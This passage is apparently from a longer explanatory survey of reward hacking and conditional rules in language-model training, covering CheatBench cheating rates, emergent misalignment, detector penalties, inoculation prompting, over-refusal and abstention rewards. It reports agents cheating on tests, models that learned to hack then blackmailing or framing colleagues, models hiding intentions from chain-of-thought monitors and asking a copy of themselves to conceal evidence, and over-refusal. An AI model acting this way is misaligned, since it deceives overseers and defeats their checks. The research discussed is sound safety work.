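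Both cases concern a single company. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares nine agents from different companies on tasks in ten categories, most with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent has to work out from visual clues where somebody took a photograph, and the image data refer to a file with the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing it does not.

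Overall cheating rates ranged from 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Rates also varied widely between categories. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of them, but it opened a forbidden proof in 62 per cent of its attempts at mathematical research. In one case, the older Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. Agents that said they suspected they were being tested cheated at least as often as the others.

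These rates don't measure how often the agents cheat in ordinary work, because the researchers planted the opportunities to cheat. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take these particular opportunities.

### From hacked tests to other misbehaviour

Research at Anthropic suggests that models that learn to cheat on coding tests can also begin to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises a November 2025 study of hacking in production training, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks with exploitable checks. The models that learned to hack also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

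Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct solutions would fail, and hinted in the prompt at ways around the tests. In runs where the model learned to hack the tests, it did so in nearly every attempt by the end of training.

The researchers then put the models into situations unrelated to coding. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that monitors AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law to gain a larger role for itself. On a scale from 0 (no misaligned behaviour) to 1 (the maximum), the five ordinary runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misalignment rose at about the point in training when hacking began, and did not rise in runs that never learned to hack.

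This supports Anthropic's finding, since Jose and Stastny used a different model and published their environment. However, both studies made the hacks easy to find, and models that discover a flaw for themselves among thousands of sound tasks might generalise differently.

### Better checks

The most direct fix is to remove the flaw. When Jose and Stastny trained the model on a patched version of their tasks, it did not learn to hack and showed less misalignment.

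Finding the flaws is harder, particularly if the agent is more capable than the people or programs looking for them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) first runs the checker in a fresh workspace and brings over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce, so the agent can't tamper with the checker's software or other inputs. A language model then searches for remaining flaws, repairs them and confirms that the checker still works. On three benchmarks, repairs by a weaker model made stronger agents' hacks succeed less often, at least when the agents were given no hints.

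Separation stops tampering, but an agent can still submit a program that only reproduces the answers the tests expect. To prevent that, the developer needs tests that the agent has not seen.

### Penalties and concealment

A developer can also run a detector during training and punish the hacks it finds. This resembles the normative restraining bolt, except that the bolt identifies every violation its labels describe, while a detector misses some hacks.

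Suppose a model passes a test honestly 30 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.3. It can also use an obvious shortcut, which the detector catches 80 per cent of the time, or a concealed one, which the detector catches 10 per cent of the time. Both shortcuts always pass the test, and each earns 1 if undetected and −1 if detected.

| What the model does | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
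|---|---|---|
| works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| uses the obvious shortcut | **1** | −0.6 |
| uses the concealed shortcut | **1** | **0.8** |

Training favours neither shortcut until the penalty is added, and then it favours the concealed one. A penalty above 6 points would make honest work the best choice, but it would have to exceed 69 points if the detector caught only 1 per cent of concealed hacks.

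The danger is greatest when the detector reads the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model that gets more reward when it leaves its intentions out of this text may learn to omit them and keep hacking. METR therefore praises OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to escape detection. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

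Mantas Mazeika, one of the CheatBench researchers, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that evading monitors can be a model's most efficient way to get reward, and that this problem was mainly theoretical until recently.

Rewarding good conduct also has side effects. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers and had begun to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned.

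### Permission to hack

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable for this task. The model still learns to hack, but hacking no longer breaks an instruction, much as a strong permission suspends an obligation. According to Jose and Stastny, this was the most reliable remedy the Anthropic study tried for preventing hacking from leading to other misbehaviour.

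The method also worked in Jose and Stastny's own experiment. Models trained with such a prompt hacked the tests but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. The result is not settled, since Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. The method can also make a model learn to hack sooner.

A prompt helps only if the developer controls the training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to give the model the same belief beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful for finding flaws. The model then praised reward hacking and defended it in debate, but its stated opinion was a poor guide to how it would generalise. After it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with scores between 0.37 and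 0.55.

Inoculation may also leave misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on examples of bad behaviour, using prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models passed standard tests, but they misbehaved again when given prompts similar in form to the training prompt, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but did not disappear when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, as they probably would in reinforcement learning.

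Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar result. After training on a mixture with 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code. Standard tests would therefore miss most of the problem. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production training, as Dubiński and colleagues note.

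### Will better models stop hacking?

One view is that hacking comes from faults in particular test environments, and that developers can repair them. Patched tasks and separated checkers support this view. So does the Distributional Shift gridworld, where the observed reward matches what the designers want and training improved behaviour at every model size.

Unclear or impossible tasks also account for some of the hacking that researchers measure. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess test so that the agent's task was to show its ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess programs, and the rate of cheating fell sharply.

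Greater ability can make honest work the easier way to earn reward. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), models must back up their answers with evidence that a program can check, and models that are better at producing this evidence bluff less. In the GRPO example above, a model that solved the task honestly in all eight attempts would earn no extra reward by taking the shortcut.

The latest comparisons show that low rates are possible. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked at a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Three models appear in both this comparison and CheatBench:

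| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 differs clearly from the other two models on both tests, which suggests that the difference between developers is real. We can't tell from them how much OpenAI's models have improved, because GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate of 47 per cent was measured on CheatBench and its successor's 0.8 per cent on a different test.

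Wang and colleagues, by contrast, expect hacking to get worse as models become more capable, because they hold that every evaluator simplifies what people want. CheatBench gives some support to this. On matched tasks, newer models found more of the planted clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and used a larger share of the clues they found.

The rate of hacking is the chance that a model finds a flaw multiplied by the chance that the model then exploits it. If an older model finds 40 per cent of the flaws and exploits half of those, it hacks 20 per cent of the time. A newer model that finds 80 per cent must exploit only a quarter of them to match that rate. Developers can therefore make progress in training models not to cheat while the rate of hacking stays the same or rises.

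That progress also has to carry over to unfamiliar settings. Telling models not to cheat usually reduced cheating on CheatBench, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when the prompt told it to submit its own work. When Phan and colleagues moved six models from their developers' agent software to a general-purpose program, GPT-6 Astra's average cheating rate fell only slightly, from 52 to 49 per cent, but the rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 42 to 97 per cent.

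## Conditional rules in the training of language models

Many of the rules that developers give a chatbot are conditional. The model should refuse if a request is harmful, say "I don't know" if it is unsure, and apply an instruction only in the cases it covers. In the notation used for the delivery cart, the rule about harmful requests is O(refuse|harmful). A badly designed reward can instead train the model to refuse every request or to refuse none.

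### Refusing harmful requests

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 prompts, of which 900 are harmful and 100 are harmless. The model earns 1 point for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one. If it refuses everything, it earns 900 points, or 90 per cent of the maximum. A model that distinguishes between the two kinds and responds correctly to 85 per cent of each earns only 850. If the developer rewards harmlessness alone, a model that refuses everything earns the maximum.

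The mix of prompts also affects what the model learns from a single word. Suppose 900 prompts are harmful and 100 are harmless, and the model earns one point for refusing a harmful prompt or helping with a harmless one. The word "kill" appears in 90 of the harmful prompts and 30 of the harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. On these prompts, a model that goes by the word alone earns 90 points by refusing and 30 by helping, even though the word is three times as common among harmless prompts (30 per cent against 10). With 500 prompts of each kind and the same percentages, it would earn 50 points by refusing and 150 by helping. Too few harmful prompts can teach the model to help with everything. If only 1 per cent of the prompts are harmful, a model that never refuses earns 99 per cent of the available points.

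More training may not correct the fault. GRPO learns only from differences in score between attempts at the same prompt, so a model that refuses a harmless question in all eight attempts learns nothing from them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability that a group of G attempts contains both good and bad responses as

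1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ,

where p is the probability of a good response. With eight attempts, this is 99 per cent at p = 0.5, but only 7.7 per cent at p = 0.01. A model that refuses a harmless question 99 times in 100 therefore learns nothing from more than nine groups in ten.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied the opposite failure, in which the model complies with a harmful prompt in every attempt. In their first experiment, this happened in half of the groups of eight attempts. On difficult prompts, the unsafe answers also became more varied during training. They attribute this to the bonus for varied output that developers often add to encourage exploration. When all the attempts earn the same reward, the bonus still favours variety but does not steer the model towards safe answers.

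### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. One common test, XSTest, includes safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues used it alongside tests of harmful requests, with these results for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B:

| Training | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | Over-refusal on XSTest |
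|---|---|---|---|
| no safety training | 52.3% | 49.7% | 0.4% |
| imitating direct refusals | 32.4% | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 18.8% | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| Beacon, their own method | 20.9% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Over-refusal after GRPO was between 0.8 and 6.4 per cent on the other three models in the main comparison, so the method doesn't always cause high over-refusal.

Their summary score averages the over-refusal rate with the rates of harmful answers on three tests. A model that refused every prompt would score 0 on each of the three tests and 100 on over-refusal, for an average error of 25 per cent. The model in the table had an average error of 39.1 per cent before safety training, so by this measure refusing every prompt would count as an improvement, even though it would make the model useless.

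Beacon gives the model a safe answer to imitate on harmful prompts, so it has something safe to learn from even when all its own attempts are unsafe. The reward depends only on safety for harmful prompts, and for harmless ones it is the lower of the safety score and the average of the scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. Suppose a refusal of a harmless prompt scores 1 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty, while a good answer scores 0.9 on all three. The refusal would earn more if only safety counted, but with the combined reward it earns 0.6 and the answer earns 0.9.

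Beacon also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour on harmless prompts. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, over-refusal was 14.4 per cent with neither this penalty nor the separate rewards. It fell to 7.8 per cent with only the penalty, 6.6 per cent with only the separate rewards, and 1.2 per cent with both. The method's inventors reported these results, and they tested models of up to 14 billion parameters.

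A low refusal rate on legitimate questions does not show that a model has learned to refuse only dangerous ones. A model that refuses 5 per cent of legitimate questions about biology might refuse 99 per cent of dangerous requests, or only 10 per cent. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore gave 19 models a control set of 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Eight models refused at least 95 per cent of the time, while another seven refused between 9 and 73 per cent. All the refusals by Anthropic's models came from a content filter in the surrounding system, so a refusal rate can describe the whole service and be weak evidence of what the model learned in training.

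### Writing the condition into the reward

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, starts from a written policy on which requests the model should refuse and how. For a request that calls for a firm refusal, a simplified rule gives 7 points to a refusal that contains a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. It deducts a point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and gives 1 point to any refusal that contains forbidden content.

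The developers use these rankings to fit a safety reward, which they combine with the score from a reward model that measures only helpfulness. The safety reward must be large enough to change the ranking where the policy requires it. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 4 points to instructions for building a bomb and 1 point to a refusal. The safety reward must then favour the refusal by more than 3 points. It should not give a refusal this advantage when the question is harmless.

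This makes the reward for refusing depend on the request, as the conditional rule does. A person or program still has to judge the request correctly. If the grader classes a question about killing a computer program as violent, the model learns to refuse it.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

The rule about uncertainty depends on a fact about the model itself. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

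They argue that right-or-wrong scoring encourages this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance is better than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

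Their repair is to state a threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 points for abstaining. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So a model gets the highest expected score by answering only if its confidence exceeds the threshold.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a confidence of 0.6 would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 0.8 it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which does not fit its own formula and would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

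The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses 3. It also tests four models from late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, a model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The table shows the average score per question with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | The same, with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same, with the check |
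|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | **0.71** | 0.61 | 0.46 | **0.55** |
| GPT-5 | **0.49** | 0.42 | 0.18 | **0.30** |
| Grok 4 | **0.49** | 0.36 | 0.22 | **0.26** |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | **0.37** | 0.34 | 0.14 | **0.17** |

The check reduced wrong answers but also removed some correct ones, so a developer would adopt it if they scored the models with the stated penalty, but not if they looked only at accuracy. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

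### What happens when models train on the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested finished models. Training models on such a score has had mixed results. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a right-or-wrong reward with a three-way reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Abstention soon fell almost to zero under the right-or-wrong reward but stayed at a meaningful level under the three-way reward. The difference comes from groups of sampled responses that contain only errors and abstentions. The right-or-wrong reward gives all of these responses 0, so the model learns nothing from them, whereas the three-way reward scores abstaining above an error.

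*KARL* (2026) found that the same three-way reward could make a model abstain too much early in training. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, learning stops. Groups of attempts with only errors and abstentions had the most influence on whether the model learned to abstain. A model that starts out weak on its training questions produces many such groups, which may explain why the two papers report different outcomes.

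Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse how abstention can spread to questions that the model should answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. A model answers 60 hard questions with a confidence of 0.3 and 40 easy ones with a confidence of 0.9. On average, it loses 1.8 points on each hard question and gains 0.6 on each easy one, which totals −84. It would score 0 by abstaining on everything and 24 by answering only the easy questions. If the model is slow to learn to tell hard questions from easy ones, it improves fastest by abstaining more on all of them. The training reward then rises from −84 towards 0 as the model stops answering.

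A model that has almost stopped answering is slow to start again. If the probability of answering is p, the effect of the reward on the model's tendency to answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01. Che and colleagues show that the pull of the usual KL penalty towards the model's original behaviour shrinks by the same factor, so the penalty is also weak when it is needed to restore answering.

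Their proof assumes that answering every question loses points on average and that the decisions for different questions depend on a shared, limited signal of confidence. They acknowledge that the version of the proof for whole answers does not cover ordinary language models, but their experiments suggest that the problem is real. Within ten training steps, models stopped answering questions that they could still solve. In the only run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model later started answering again.

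GRPO adds another fault, because it divides each score by the group's standard deviation. Take a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, and a penalty of λ. The average is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is 0.331λ, so the wrong answer gets a value of

(−λ + λ/8) / 0.331λ = −2.65,

whatever λ is. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, the designer's penalty has no effect and the threshold moves to 0.5. At a confidence of 0.6, answering has an average value of 0.6 × 2.65 − 0.4 × 2.65 = 0.53. Training therefore favours answering, although the designer set a threshold of 0.75.

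### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and state its confidence c during training. The developer applies the threshold afterwards, by withholding answers with a confidence below t. To reward accurate confidence, the training program uses the *Brier score*, which subtracts (Y − c)² points, where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability q, the expected loss is

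q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²,

which is smallest at c = q. With q = 0.6, a model loses 0.24 points by reporting 0.6 and 0.4 points by claiming certainty.

The Brier score alone would create a new source of easy reward. A model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, report a confidence of 0 and lose nothing. The training program therefore also gives 1 point for a correct answer. If the model honestly reports the probability q that its answer is correct, the expected total is q − q(1 − q) = q², so the model earns more by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

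Damani, Puri and colleagues had already trained models on this combination in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They report that it improved accuracy and made stated confidence more reliable, whereas rewarding correctness alone often made confidence less reliable. Che and colleagues also found that training on reported confidence raised accuracy and the share of questions answered.

### Instructions that apply only sometimes

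Users and developers also write conditional rules into prompts, such as "if the order total exceeds the limit, flag it; otherwise approve". *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow such rules in realistic prompts. Its 707 instructions come from 50 applications of AI agents and average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. A program, a language model or a combination of the two checks each requirement.

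OpenAI's o1-mini met 59.8 per cent of the plain requirements but only 37.5 per cent of the conditional ones. GPT-4o met 58.0 and 35.1 per cent. None of the 15 models met more than 41.5 per cent of the conditional requirements. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the figures are a poor guide to how well current models do, but they show that a condition can make a requirement much harder to meet.

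To find out why four of the models had failed some conditional requirements, Qi and colleagues removed the conditions from them, so that the requirements always applied. If a model then succeeded, they attributed the original failure to misjudging the condition. This accounted for more than 30 per cent of the failures. In the remaining cases, the model still failed. The estimate is rough because removing a condition also simplifies the instruction.

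Benchmarks differ in how they score a conditional instruction when its condition does not hold. *AGENTIF* leaves those cases out of the score. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) has its grader count them as satisfied, which repeats the empty-street problem. If a test contains ten conditional instructions and the condition holds for only two, a model that fails both would score 80% under the *EnterpriseRAG* rule and 0% under the *AGENTIF* rule.

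| What the model does | Untriggered cases left out | Untriggered cases counted as satisfied | Untriggered cases where it rightly does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| never takes the action | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| always takes the action | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| takes it only under the condition | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither scoring method distinguishes a model that follows the rule from one that takes the action everywhere. If a developer used either score as a reward, training would not favor following the rule over always taking the action. Rules with an "otherwise" part are easier to score fairly. In *Video-IFBench* (2026), a test of models that take video as input, the grader identifies which branch applies and then checks whether the response carries out the tasks in that branch. A model that always follows the same branch therefore fails whenever the other one applies.

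Short conditional rules can be easy for a model. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, followed one set correctly 96.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the model's internal state at one layer with the state from a prompt where the condition had the opposite outcome, the model's answer reversed in 99 per cent of cases. Copying information about which answer to give had almost no effect at that layer. The model seems to test the condition first and choose the action later, at least for simple rules.

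### Misreading the condition or exploiting the reward

A model that refuses a harmless question may have mistaken it for a harmful one, or it may be able to tell the two apart but have learned to refuse both because that earned reward. Better examples of the condition would help only with the first problem, and fixing the second requires a different reward.

One way to distinguish them is to ask the model separately whether a request is harmful and compare its judgement with its behaviour. The figures here are made up:

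| Likely fault | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Judges requests correctly when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| misreads the condition | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| learned to refuse everywhere | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| learned to refuse nowhere | 3% | 1% | 95% |

The direction of the errors also helps distinguish misreading from a faulty reward. Misreading usually produces errors in both directions, whereas a faulty reward pushes the model towards whichever action earned more. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model trained mostly on harmful prompts may misread harmless ones as harmful, which also produces errors in one direction.

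The research on abstention contains examples of both. Che and colleagues' models stopped answering questions they could still solve, so the training reward was the cause. The four models that scored below zero under stated penalties could have earned more by abstaining, so they were not exploiting the test. They probably overestimated how often they were right, though a habit of guessing learned in earlier training could have had the same effect.

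A model can also detect its uncertainty but give it too little weight. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave Gemma 27B different confidence thresholds for answering. The model abstained more often as the threshold rose or its confidence fell. But a 10-point rise in its confidence offset only about a 6.6-point rise in the threshold, so it didn't compare the two as instructed.

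Judging a rule's condition separately from its action can reduce misreading. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a language model decides which rules apply to a task by seeing each rule's condition but not its action, so it cannot select a rule merely because the action looks useful. The model also answers "no" when it is unsure whether the condition holds. This default suits rules about formatting better than rules about danger, where wrongly ignoring a rule may do more harm than wrongly applying it.

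### What carries over from restraining bolts

A model that gets one reward for a finished reply cannot procrastinate, so the rewards from rewarding compliance and from punishing violations differ only by a constant. GRPO removes this constant by subtracting the group's average reward, so the two methods train the model identically. Kalai and colleagues use the same equivalence when they replace the penalty for errors with a reward of t for abstaining.

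A language model could also learn to procrastinate if a developer rewarded every turn of a conversation. Suppose a support assistant earns 1 point for each turn in which it breaks no rule and 5 points for solving the customer's problem. Solving it in 3 turns earns 8 points, but taking 20 turns earns 25. Penalizing violations instead would avoid this, as it does for the merchant.

In a single reply, the model has little influence over the trigger because the user has already written the request. It has more in longer tasks. For example, an agent that may delete files only if the user confirms could press the user for confirmation, much as Pac-Man could walk up to an orange ghost to gain permission to eat it. This influence can also be useful, as when a model that must abstain when unsure looks up the answer.

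Strict rankings cause the same problem in language models. If avoiding harm ranks strictly above being helpful, and every answer has a small chance of doing harm, the model's best policy is to refuse every request, just as the self-driving car's best policy is to never leave its garage.

The guarantees for computed penalties are harder to transfer to language models. They depend on correct labels for triggers and violations, and in language-model training these labels often come from another model. The training method may also change the reward. Q-learning uses the designer's penalty as given, whereas GRPO rescales it within each group and can remove the difference between penalties of 1 and 9.
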